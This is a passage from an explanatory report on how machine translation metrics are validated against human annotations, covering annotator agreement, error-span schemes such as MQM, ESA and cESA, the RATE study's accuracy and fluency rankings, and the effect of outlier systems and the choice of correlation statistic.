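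They also measured agreement on the marks with F1, which is 1 when all of one annotator's marks match the other's and 0 when none do. F1 was 0.51 when a single shared character counted as a match. When the severity also had to match, it was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. F1 for identifying segments with no errors was 0.10, partly because the segments were long and few were error-free. The disagreement over minor errors matters more as systems improve, because strong systems differ mainly in minor errors.

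*LQM* (2026) reports higher agreement between two annotators, who marked 377 items under a scheme derived from MQM. F1 was 0.82 when marks only had to overlap and 0.44 when they had to begin and end at the same places. Kappa for severity was 0.43. The two sets of figures do not show that one scheme is more reliable than the other, because they come from different texts and people agree more easily about a translation with many obvious errors.

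Annotators can also agree closely because many translations share an obvious fault. WMT's 2025 evaluation used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors and then give an overall score. For most languages alpha was again below 0.667, but for English to Egyptian Arabic it was above 0.90 on every kind of text. The Apple team found that about 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the annotators had given them a score of 0. Two annotators can easily agree on those zeros without agreeing about the quality of the other 40%. The four language models in the study gave the Modern Standard Arabic translations high scores because the meaning was right, and their agreement with the annotators was negative. The annotators were right for a company that needs Egyptian Arabic, but a reader who is happy with Modern Standard Arabic would consider their scores badly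 biased.

Annotators may even agree more because they see less context. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, describe work by Sheila Castilho in which annotators agreed most when scoring isolated sentences in random order, less when scoring sentences in context, and least when scoring whole documents. Castilho suspected that people without context forgive ambiguous translations, which would make their scores more reliable but less valid.

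### One slider used in different ways

Knowles and Lo studied the common set of about 100 segments that WMT's annotators scored in 2022. Among the 17 annotators for English to Japanese, the rank correlation between two annotators' scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.69. For most annotators who scored segments twice, the two scores typically differed by no more than 5 points, but for some the typical difference was as high as 29.

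Converting to z-scores gives all annotators the same average and spread, but it does not change the shape of a distribution. It can also magnify noise. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave all 100 segments scores between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Moving the slider by one point, perhaps six pixels on the screen, therefore changes the z-score by 1.3. For an annotator whose scores have a standard deviation of 20, the same change would take 26 points.

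Knowles and Lo recommend calculating the average and standard deviation from the common set, so that a difference between two annotators cannot come from the systems they were assigned. When WMT calculated them separately for each task, the rank correlation between an annotator's raw scores and z-scores was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76. The common set adds annotation work, especially when many annotators do only a little each.

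Organisers could also use the common set to keep only annotators who agree with one another. Knowles and Lo warn that this might remove legitimate differences, for example between speakers of different dialects. It could also turn noise into bias. Suppose seven of ten annotators favour literal translations and three do not. Their disagreement lowers the reliability of the scores, so anyone who checks reliability can see a problem. If the organisers drop the three, reliability rises, but all the remaining annotators share a bias towards literal translations.

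### Errors that annotators miss

MQM and ESA also require annotators to find the errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested how many they miss by giving professional translators finished annotations of WMT 2023 news translations for a second pass. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and did not know who had made the existing ones. Some received their own earlier work, some a colleague's, and some the output of an automatic metric that marks errors.

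| | Own marks, Chinese to English | Own marks, English to German | Colleague's marks, Chinese to English | Colleague's marks, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10.9% | 10.2% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| Changed | 7.8% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Kept | 81.3% | 83.4% | 61.9% | 67.3% |
| Added, as a share of the original number | 30.1% | 41.0% | 59.2% | 54.6% |

Even when translators reviewed their own annotations, they added three or four errors for every ten they had first marked and deleted only about one. On a first pass, they therefore seem to miss real errors more often than they mark false ones.

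Independent annotators also agreed more often after the second pass. Riley and colleagues compared annotations from people who had not seen each other's marks. For English to German, these annotators agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the two were tied, in about 57% of cases after one pass and 65% after two. For Chinese to English, agreement rose from about 53% to 57%. The gain is evidence of less random error, but the annotators could still share a bias.

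A second pass that starts from a metric's marks is cheaper because it needs only one human annotator. It brought the results closer to those of two human passes in nearly every comparison. But annotators may accept the metric's mistakes, which makes the method risky for gold scores. Riley and colleagues tested this by adding false major-error marks to short stretches of text that no annotator had marked. On average, translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German, and one translator left 78.8%. If organisers used such annotations to test the same metric, the accepted mistakes would raise its correlation.

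*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* offers evidence that annotators miss some kinds of error more than others. Highly skilled professional translators using its scheme, RATE, marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked under ESA, while WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the translators marked. The paper attributes the difference to subtle problems that WMT's annotators overlooked, although the translators may have been overzealous.

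Two automatic metrics, XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA-MQM, found 81% to 85% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked, but only 33% to 44% of those in the RATE annotations. If the extra RATE errors are real, the metrics and WMT's annotators miss many of the same problems. WMT's gold scores would then make these metrics look better than they are, much as in the example of metric 2.

### Human annotators ranked alongside metrics

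One way to judge a metric's correlation is to compare it with a person's. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) used WMT test sets with several sets of human scores. They treated one set of MQM scores as the gold standard and ranked the other human scores among the metrics. To keep the comparison fair, they used only segments that no one had scored in more than one set.

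The table gives results for ranking systems. The statistic, soft pairwise accuracy, measures how well a set of scores reproduces the gold order of each pair of systems and the confidence in that order:

| Test set | A leading metric | Other MQM scores | Human scores from other schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, English to German | 86.8 (BLEURT-0.2) | 96.5, 90.4 | 95.6, 85.9, 84.6 (SQM) |
| 2020, Chinese to English | 72.6 (BLEURT-0.2) | 92.1, 88.1 | 89.3, 87.9, 79.2 (SQM) |
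| 2022, English to German | 94.9 (MetricX-23-QE) | 94.5, 92.6 | 66.6 (DA+SQM) |
| 2022, English to Chinese | 87.7 (MetricX-23) | 87.2, 80.8 | 83.0 (DA+SQM) |
| 2023, English to German | 94.5 (GEMBA-MQM) | 93.5, 93.2, 88.9 | 91.2 (DA+SQM), 90.4, 89.1 (ESA) |
| 2023, Chinese to English | 93.2 (GEMBA-MQM) | 95.5, 95.2 | 86.3 (DA+SQM) |
| 2024, English to Spanish | 86.1 (CometKiwi-XXL) | – | 80.1 (ESA) |

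In 2020, the MQM scores not used as the gold standard ranked above every metric. From 2022 on, the best metrics matched or slightly outranked such scores, except for Chinese to English in 2023, and they usually outranked human scores collected under other schemes. Human scores did even worse at the segment level. The findings held when Proietti and colleagues used a different set of human scores as the gold standard.

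They still think it is too early to say that metrics have matched human evaluators. Their segment-level statistic favours continuous scores, which puts human scores at a disadvantage because they come in steps. Some of the annotation may also have been poor. For English to German in 2023, most of the human scores did no better than BLEU in a comparison of only 145 segments. The test sets may have been too easy as well. On the 2024 data, a metric that measures only the translation's fluency, without using the source, did as well as the ESA annotators at ranking systems.

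Random error alone can also make a metric correlate better with the gold scores than a human annotator does. If the gold scores have a reliability of 0.25, a second, equally reliable annotator correlates with them at only 0.25, because both sets of scores contain noise. A metric that would correlate at 0.80 with error-free scores reaches 0.40, because it adds no random error. The average of nine such annotators would reach 0.43. So a metric that outperforms one annotator may still be a worse judge than a panel. The effect is weaker for system rankings.

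Proietti and colleagues ask what a higher rank means once metrics outrank human annotators. A metric that beats DA+SQM annotators on MQM gold scores may judge translations better, or it may only produce scores that resemble MQM's. A metric that beats other MQM annotators may also be a better judge, or it may only match the particular people who supplied the gold scores. If a metric is only matching the gold scores more closely, a further rise in correlation doesn't mean that it judges translations better.

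### Metrics that learn the annotators' habits

Training a metric on human scores teaches it to predict everything in those scores, including the annotators' habits and the weights in the formula. When WMT tests the metric on new scores from the same scheme, the shared habits raise its correlation. This may be why metrics trained on DA did relatively well on the DA+SQM scores of 2023. But GEMBA-MQM did well without such training, using only a few annotated examples in its prompt, so this cannot explain every metric that matches or beats human annotators.

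Freitag and colleagues found a possible example in 2021. They damaged one human translation of each Chinese segment, gave the metrics another human translation as the reference, and checked whether each metric scored the intact version higher. A metric gets 1 if it always did and −1 if it never did. With the punctuation removed, BLEURT-20 scored 0.93, but COMET-MQM_2021, trained on Google's MQM scores, scored only 0.24. A version of it that uses no reference scored −0.20, so more often than not it scored the text without punctuation higher. Freitag and colleagues suggested that these metrics had learned to ignore punctuation, since a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1 points under Google's formula.

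However, low weights cannot be the whole explanation. COMET-MQM_2021 also did badly when a sentence was missing, which would normally be a major error under MQM. It scored −0.07, compared with 0.91 for BLEURT-20.

A metric can also pick up the opinions of individual annotators. Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, asked a language model to mark errors in a translation after showing it how a human annotator had marked other systems' translations of the same text. They tested it on data from WMT 2023, for which three rounds of MQM annotation exist, with a different person annotating each translation in each round. The first round served as the gold standard. The figures are F1 scores out of 100 for marking the same characters as that round:

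| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, second round | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Human annotators, third round | 38.5 | 39.2 |
| Metric with examples from the first round | 45.7 | 57.5 |
| Metric with examples from the second round | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| Program that only copies marks from the first-round examples | 27.6 | 36.5 |

The metric agreed with the gold annotators much better than other professionals did when its examples came from those same annotators. This advantage disappeared when the examples came from the second round, although the texts, the language model and the amount of help were the same. The metric did much better than the copying program, so it had not simply copied the marks. Its average for the two language pairs fell from 51.6 to 27.1 when the examples were by the same person but from a different text, so the examples helped by showing that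 person's view of the particular text rather than their general style.

Ordinary trained metrics have no such examples for a new test set, so they can learn only broader scoring habits. But the experiment shows how much closer a metric can get to one annotator's scores without getting closer to anyone else's.

Finkelstein and colleagues also gave the metric the combined marks from the second and third rounds. For Chinese to English, the metric then found 53.9% of the text the gold annotators had marked, up from 41.3% with the second round alone. The share of its own marks that matched theirs fell from 36.7% to 29.9%, so its F1 score hardly changed. The researchers think many of the supposed false alarms were real errors that the gold annotators had missed. Scoring against gold marks penalizes a metric for correctly marking such errors.

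## Later schemes, and what each counts as quality

Even without noise or bias, two schemes can disagree because they define quality differently. This may have happened in WMT's 2023 English-to-German evaluation. On the segments that *Error Span Annotation* re-examines, MQM annotators put the human translation significantly ahead of all twelve machine systems, while DA+SQM annotators put it in the second group. About 60% of the errors MQM annotators marked in the human translation concerned fluency or style. Such errors are usually minor under MQM and lose a translation few points, whereas DA+SQM annotators score with a slider and can deduct as much for them as seems right.

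The paper suggests this explanation but still counts the result against DA+SQM, because it assumes the human translation deserves first place. Without that assumption, both groups may have read the translation equally well but applied different standards. A metric that ranked the human translation second would then be correct by only one of those standards.

### ESA: marks first, then a score

WMT used Error Span Annotation (ESA) in 2024 and 2025. Annotators see the source text beside one system's translation and mark each error as minor or major, without choosing a category. They then give each segment a score from 0 to 100, using the marks as a reminder of the errors they found. No formula connects the marks to the score.

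For example, one system translated "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted" into German using the words for cabbages and lard, and the annotator gave it 17. Another translation left out only the speaker's label and got 86. A third translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" using the verb for typing something in. That verb also led to the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two words and gave the sentence 70. MQM's formula would have deducted points for both marks, but an ESA annotator can see that they are one mistake.

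ESA annotators can also give a long passage the same score as an equally good short one, which the MQM formula often prevents. In the 2024 evaluation, the labels on the scale described how much meaning survived: none at 0, some at 33, most at 66, and a perfect translation at 100. An ESA score is therefore an overall judgment, mainly about meaning, by someone who has just looked for errors.

To test the scheme, the researchers had eight bilingual speakers and ten translators annotate German translations with ESA, while ten experienced MQM annotators marked the same texts. ESA came as close to WMT's MQM ranking of the systems as the repeat of MQM did, but less close when the researchers replaced the annotators' scores with the MQM formula applied to their marks. Other results were mixed:

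| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per segment | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Pearson correlation between two groups of annotators | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Pearson correlation between the same annotators' scores, two months apart | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Kendall correlation between the same annotators' scores, two months apart | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| Damaged copy scored below the original | 86% | 78% |
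| Damaged words marked as an error | 56% | 76% |

MQM annotators earned twice as much per hour, so a segment cost about 35% as much under ESA as under MQM (34 ÷ (2 × 49)). Agreement between groups is harder to compare, because both ESA groups used the same interface, while for MQM the researchers compared their own annotators with WMT's, who had used a different tool and marked about six times as many errors (3.37 per segment against 0.53). The researchers had no annotation times for DA+SQM and could not repeat it, so the study doesn't show how ESA compares with DA+SQM on cost or agreement.

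The last two rows come from copies in which the researchers had replaced some words with random ones. ESA annotators often lowered the score without marking the damage, so the marks were less complete than the scores. This matters when annotators' marks are used as the correct answers, as they were in a separate WMT (2026) task for metrics that locate errors.

### Two translations side by side

In ESA and ordinary MQM, annotators see one translation at a time. An annotator may mark an error in one system's output and later miss the same error in another's. The second system then gets a better gold score even though it made the error too, and a metric that scores the two translations equally is counted as wrong.

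In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently annotators mark an error that two translations share. They chose pairs of systems of similar quality from WMT's 2023 news data, and the same three professional translators annotated each document under every layout. When annotators saw one translation at a time, they marked a shared error consistently in 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw both translations together, the figures were 68% and 79%. Consistency also rose between translations that had not appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' own standards.

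Agreement between annotators improved less. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German, still far below the usual rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.667. In a third layout, annotators only chose the better translation, without marking anything. This cost about a third less than MQM, and alpha was 0.24 for both language pairs, but annotators were less able to distinguish translations that differed only slightly.

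The side-by-side layout also affected which errors annotators found. For Chinese to English, they marked more accuracy errors than before, although the guidelines and the formula had not changed. Screen layout can therefore influence how much of a score comes from meaning and how much from wording, though the ranking of systems stayed much the same in this study.

### cESA and the gold scores of 2026

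Contrastive ESA (cESA) applies the same idea to ESA. Annotators see several translations of a document, mark errors in each, and score each in steps of five points. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) also rewrote the labels on the scale. A score of 85 or more means the translation is complete and perfectly natural, and needs little or no proofreading. From 45 to 60, the main ideas are there but the text needs substantial revision, and at 20 or below someone has to translate it again.

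The 2024 ESA labels describe how much of the meaning a translation preserves. The cESA labels also cover how natural the text is and how much work it would take to repair, so a translation that keeps all the meaning in stiff language could score higher on the older scale.

Zouhar and colleagues tested cESA on English-to-Japanese translations from WMT 2025. The test covered 97 segments from news, social media and short videos. Of the 12 translations of each text, nine came from machine systems and one from a human translator, and two were duplicates that served to check the annotators. Different documents appeared with one, two, three or four translations per screen:

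| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two annotators (points) | Average difference between one annotator's two scores (points) | Place of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 5 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 4 (tied) |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 3 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which took 31% less time than showing one. Agreement between annotators improved by more than the margin of error, but annotators' agreement with themselves did not. In a smaller test with one translation per screen, the new labels and a tutorial alone reduced the difference between two annotators from 15.9 points under ESA to 13.4, but annotation time rose from 151 to 167 seconds per segment.

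The human translation rose from fifth place to third, although neither the translations nor the instructions had changed. It scored 1.0 point below Cohere's Command A system when annotators saw one translation per screen, and 3.2 points above it when they saw three. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that a stronger translation on the same screen lowers a score by about half a point, which is too little to explain a swing of 4.2 points. With so few segments, the swing could be due to chance. Annotators may also appreciate a human translator's choices more once they have seen how several machines handled the same sentence. A metric that rates Command A above the human translation gains credit when annotators see one translation per screen and loses it when they see three.

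cESA scores are the gold standard for the metrics that WMT tested in 2026 on 21 language pairs. Two further rules affect what they measure. Each source text comes with instructions, and WMT counts a failure to follow them as an error, so a good translation in the wrong format can lose points. A metric that never sees the instructions cannot predict this. The organisers also planned to sample weaker systems less and less as annotation went on. This saves money for the close contests at the top but leaves the weaker systems' scores less certain.

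The cESA guidelines also tell annotators to give a translation into the wrong language a score of 0, but some metrics rank such translations highly. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, generated up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents from WMT's 2026 test set, and at first selected the one with the best combined rank under two metrics that need no reference. About 145 of the selected translations were in the wrong language, including 54 of the 198 for Kazakh. Most of the 145 were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Such a translation can preserve the meaning of the source, but it is useless to people who asked for a different language.

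### One set of annotations, several rankings

Most comparisons of annotation schemes use different annotators for each scheme, so differences in the results reflect the annotators' skill and habits as well as the schemes' definitions of quality. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (RATE) avoids this problem by collecting enough information to calculate several scores from one set of annotations.

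Thirteen professional translators annotated eight Russian translations of each of 497 English segments, one by a human and one by each of the seven best machine systems from WMT 2024. They typically spent more than six minutes on each translation of a segment. They marked errors with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, then scored accuracy and fluency separately, each out of 100.

The researchers turned these annotations into three overall scores. They used the average of accuracy and fluency in place of an ESA score. For an MQM score, they counted severities 4 and 5 as major errors (five points each) and 2 and 3 as minor errors (one point each), and gave severity 1 no points. The RATE score is the sum of the severities. The MQM and RATE scores can differ a lot. Five errors of severity 3 receive the same total penalty as one error of severity 5 under MQM, but three times the penalty under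 RATE.

RATE thus gives more weight to errors of form, such as clumsy grammar or style, than to errors of meaning. A typical segment had 1.56 errors of meaning with an average severity of 3.89, and 3.00 errors of form with an average severity of 2.74. Multiplied together, these figures add about 6.1 points to the RATE score for meaning and about 8.2 for form.

The table gives the places of five of the eight translations under each score:

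| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average of the two | MQM score | RATE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dubformer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Unbabel Tower 70B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Yandex | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Some of these differences are tiny. The human translation leads Dubformer by only 0.07 points on the average score, and the top three are statistically tied on the RATE score. The disagreement between accuracy and fluency is more serious. GPT-4, which is not in the table, beats Yandex by 4.3 points on accuracy but trails it by 8.0 on fluency. The eight translations form 28 pairs, and 8 of those pairs have opposite orders on the two scales. A metric that measured accuracy perfectly would therefore get only 20 of the 28 pairs right when tested against the fluency scores.

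The winner depends on how much accuracy counts. The human translation scores 80.81 for accuracy and 87.08 for fluency, and Dubformer scores 83.65 and 84.08. If the total is a weighted average of the two scores, Dubformer wins when accuracy's weight exceeds 0.51. Claude 3.5 overtakes the human translation only when that weight exceeds 0.84. A publisher of technical manuals and a publisher of magazines could choose different weights and pick different winners from the same annotations.

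The same thing happened with WMT's own ESA annotations of these segments. The human translation came third by the annotators' overall scores, but first when the researchers applied the MQM formula to the same annotators' error marks. Noise is a more likely cause here, since the overall scores did not significantly separate the top seven translations.

The study covers one language pair, and most of its researchers work at Yandex, whose system was one of the eight. They believe the choice of annotators may matter more than the scheme. Their own staff repeated the ESA annotation and marked 3.34 errors per segment, while WMT's annotators had marked 0.65. But differences in annotator skill cannot explain why accuracy and fluency rank the systems differently within the RATE data, because the same translators gave both scores.

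With annotations like these, researchers can test a metric without first settling on one definition of quality. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) uses the RATE data as its gold standard and reports separately how well automatic judges choose the better of two translations by accuracy, by fluency and by MQM score.

### Should a human translation come first?

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human references were among the winners in 7 of 11 language pairs, and took this as a sign that ESA works. The same check had served as an argument for MQM, and it made sense when people translated better than machines in every respect. In the RATE data, however, the human translation was the most fluent but only the third most accurate. If these scores are right, a scheme meant to measure accuracy would be measuring something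 else as well if it put the human translation first.

The check also depends on how the human translator worked. WMT's 2026 data include two human entries, one translated from scratch and one made by correcting machine output. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that ranked the corrected output first or second for every language pair it covered, with an average place of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for the translations from scratch. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the judge may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as corrected machine output tends to do. The rule that humans should come first cannot show which explanation is right, since people produced both entries.

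A very low ranking for a human translation, such as the last place the crowd workers gave it in 2020, is still worth investigating. But we can't use the rule to choose between two careful schemes when one ranks a human translation first and the other ranks it third.

### When one kind of error dominates the gold scores

Even a scheme that counts both accuracy and fluency can reward metrics mainly for one of them. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* shows how this happens with MQM. The researchers divided the errors marked in five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024 into adequacy and fluency errors, and calculated a separate score for each kind. In each dataset, the two scores ranked between 26% and 33% of system pairs in opposite orders, close to the 8 in 28 (29%) for accuracy and fluency in the RATE data.

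The full MQM score is roughly the sum of an adequacy score and a fluency score, so whichever varies more between systems mostly determines the ranking. If some systems lose one point for errors of meaning (adequacy) and others lose five, while all lose about one for fluency, the differences in the total will come almost entirely from adequacy. In the WMT data, the variance between systems was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. When adequacy and fluency ranked a pair of systems differently, the full score agreed with adequacy 86% of the time.

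There are two possible reasons for this imbalance. Annotators may consider errors of meaning more serious, which is a judgment about quality that the researchers chose to respect. Or the systems in the test may just happen to differ more in adequacy than in fluency. To isolate the second reason, the researchers used the F-statistic:

F = variation between the systems' averages ÷ variation between segments within each system

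If annotators doubled the penalty for every adequacy error, the numerator and denominator of F would grow by the same factor, and F would not change. A large F therefore shows that the systems are far apart, whatever the size of the penalties. The average F was 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so part of the advantage WMT's test gives to metrics focused on meaning comes from which systems entered the competition.

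The proposed correction builds artificial systems out of existing translations. Suppose ten systems have translated a test set. For each segment, the method sorts the ten translations by adequacy score. The first artificial system gets the best translation of every segment, the second gets the second best, and so on, so the ten artificial systems differ greatly in adequacy. Sorting by fluency produces ten more. The balanced test uses these twenty systems in place of the original ten and needs no new annotation.

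The table shows how often each metric ordered pairs of systems correctly in each test, and its rank among 13 metrics. The researchers trained two experimental metrics, AdequacyX and FluencyX, on only one kind of error each.

| Metric | Sided with adequacy when the two conflicted (WMT systems) | Accuracy on WMT systems (place) | Accuracy on balanced systems (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 78% | 0.889 (1) | 0.805 (7) |
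| AdequacyX | 65% | 0.881 (4) | 0.847 (1) |
| MetricX, the study's version | 58% | 0.862 (7) | 0.833 (3) |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 0.850 (8) | 0.800 (8) |
| BLEU | 71% | 0.726 (11) | 0.726 (10) |
| FluencyX | 22% | 0.697 (13) | 0.676 (12) |

The changes for CometKiwi and MetricX fit the researchers' conclusion that a test favours metrics whose balance of adequacy and fluency is like its own. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because AdequacyX was trained only on errors of meaning and still came first in the balanced test. CometKiwi's accuracy also fell from 92% to 87% on pairs where adequacy and fluency agreed, while MetricX's fell only from 93% to 90%. CometKiwi may have had more trouble with the artificial systems for some other reason.

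The artificial systems also have a weakness, because the researchers built them with the same human scores that later served as the gold standard. The "best" system therefore contains many translations whose errors the annotators missed, and a metric that finds those errors loses credit. The artificial systems are also unrealistic, since no real system is consistently third best at conveying meaning. The balanced test shows how much a ranking depends on the mix of systems, but its own ranking is not necessarily closer to the truth. The researchers leave users to decide how much each kind of error should matter.

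### Style and non-literal translation

Adequacy and fluency do not cover everything a reader may want. A translation of a joke can be accurate and grammatical without being funny. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added style as a third standard. Its annotators compared pairs of Chinese translations and chose the better one for faithfulness to the source, for fluency, for consistency of style, and overall. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed least about style. Kappa for style was 0.57 for translations from English and 0.62 for those from Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.81 for faithfulness. A scheme that gives style more weight may therefore produce noisier gold scores, even if it comes closer to what readers care about.

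Gao and colleagues then had a language model make the same comparisons for six translation systems. One of them, ALMA-13B-R, had one of the best CometKiwi scores but the second-lowest score for faithfulness. CometKiwi usually scores the more adequate translation higher when adequacy and fluency conflict, but it may still measure adequacy poorly. The faithfulness scores came from an automatic judge, so they don't prove that CometKiwi was wrong about this system.

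The standards probably conflict most in literature. A translator may replace a pun with one that works in the new language, or move an image to another line to save the rhythm. An MQM annotator could mark either change as a mistranslation, and the scheme has no way to record that it was a good idea. RATE suggests that literary texts and informal posts may benefit from putting fluency before perfect accuracy.

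Metrics that do well on ordinary text can also fail on this material. *Beyond Literal Mapping* collected 7,530 human scores for translations from four areas where a literal version often does not work, and found traditional metrics inaccurate there. Language models used as judges lacked knowledge of expressions newer than their training data and scored inconsistently. A high correlation on news articles is therefore weak evidence that a metric works for novels, even if the news annotators made no mistakes.

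## How the statistic and the systems compared change the ranking of metrics

Researchers can rank the same metrics differently even when they use the same gold scores, because "correlation" can refer to several statistics. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, applied four of them to the same human and metric scores for individual translations from WMT's 2024 English-to-German data. The metric bright-qe came 14th of 26 under one statistic and 5th under another, while BLEURT-20 went from 6th to 13th. The choice of translation systems in the test can also change the ranking.

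### One very bad system

In Pearson's r, a system far from all the others can outweigh them. Take five invented systems:

| System | Gold score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 87 | 71 |
| B | 85 | 67 |
| C | 83 | 73 |
| D | 81 | 69 |
| E | 44 | 50 |

The metric ranks A, B, C and D no better than chance. It orders three of the six pairs correctly, and Pearson's r is exactly 0. With E included, the two sets of scores average 76 and 66. Multiplying each system's two differences from these averages gives 55, 9, 49, 15 and 512, which add up to 640. The squared differences add up to 1,300 and 340, so r = 640 ÷ √(1,300 × 340) = 0.96. The correlation is high only because the metric gives E, a bad system, a low score.

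Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same effect in WMT's 2019 data, which used DA scores. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were much worse than the rest. These are the correlations with and without them:

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| YiSi-1 (compares embeddings with the reference) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
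| ESIM (trained on human scores) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 (compares embeddings with the source) | 0.92 | −0.01 |

When all the systems are included, BLEU seems almost as good as YiSi-1. Without the outliers, the gap between their correlations with human scores grows from 0.02 to 0.11, and YiSi-2 has no relation to the human scores of the other 20 systems. The correlation for a different implementation of BLEU fell from 0.92 to 0.42.

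An outlier can also lower a correlation. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English-to-Russian system, and its correlation was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it. For Gujarati to English, most metrics overrated one poor system, and BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 without that system. Removing it hides a real mistake by the metrics, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

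To identify outliers, they calculate a version of the z-score from medians, because extreme values distort an ordinary mean and standard deviation:

z = (gold score − median) ÷ (1.483 × median distance from the median)

They remove a system if its z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the invented example, the median score is 83, and the distances from it are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 39, with a median of 2. System E has a z of −39 ÷ 2.97 = −13, while A has 1.3. The rule uses only the human scores because if people rate a system as average but a metric gives it an extreme score, the metric has made an error that the test should count.

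### A narrow range of quality

A correlation also falls when the systems in a test are close in quality, even if the metric makes errors of the same size. Suppose a metric's score is the gold score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the gold scores of the systems have a standard deviation of s, then:

r = s ÷ √(s² + 3²)

The correlation is 0.95 when s is 9, 0.71 when s is 3, and 0.32 when s is 1. A metric with 0.95 on one test set may therefore be no better than a metric with 0.32 on another.

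Comparing only a few systems makes it hard to tell whether metrics fail on strong systems. In 2019 WMT's organisers recalculated the correlations after dropping the weakest systems one by one. For 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlations fell, and they were near zero or negative for the best four systems. Mathur and colleagues checked this by calculating correlations for four systems at a time, from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so that the number of systems stayed the same. The correlations rose and fell with no consistent trend. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with the human scores was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems are too few for this method to show whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve.

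### Pairwise accuracy

WMT has changed its system-level statistic three times, as Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) recount in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. Until 2013 it used Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Spearman's correlation ignores how far apart two systems' scores are, so a metric was penalized as much for swapping two nearly equal systems as for swapping two very different ones. WMT switched to Pearson's r in 2014. In 2021 it adopted pairwise accuracy (the share of system pairs in the right order), partly because of the problem with outliers.

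Leaving ties aside, pairwise accuracy equals (τ + 1) ÷ 2, so it ranks metrics the same way Kendall's tau does. In the invented example, accuracy is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 without system E and 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 with it. The outlier still raises accuracy because the metric gets all four of E's pairs right. The effect is limited, though, since each of N systems appears in 2 ÷ N of the pairs, however bad it is.

Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart two systems' scores are, which brought back the fault of Spearman's correlation. If people cannot separate two systems, chance decides which one has the higher gold score, but a metric still gains or loses a full point on that pair. The statistic is also coarse. For English to German in 2022, there were 14 systems and 91 pairs, and the 21 metrics in Thompson and colleagues' analysis had only 11 different scores. The best metric ordered 74 pairs correctly, the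 next best 72, and the next five tied at 70.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which also takes into account how certain each ranking is. For each pair of systems, the method randomly exchanges the two systems' scores on some of the segments and recalculates the difference between their averages. It does this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these trials in which the first system leads by at least as much as it did in reality. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 means that the two are indistinguishable. Each pair has one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric scores:

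soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of (1 − |p from human scores − p from metric scores|)

Some invented cases show the difference between the two statistics:

| p from human scores | p from metric scores | Credit under pairwise accuracy | Credit under soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.48 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.57 |

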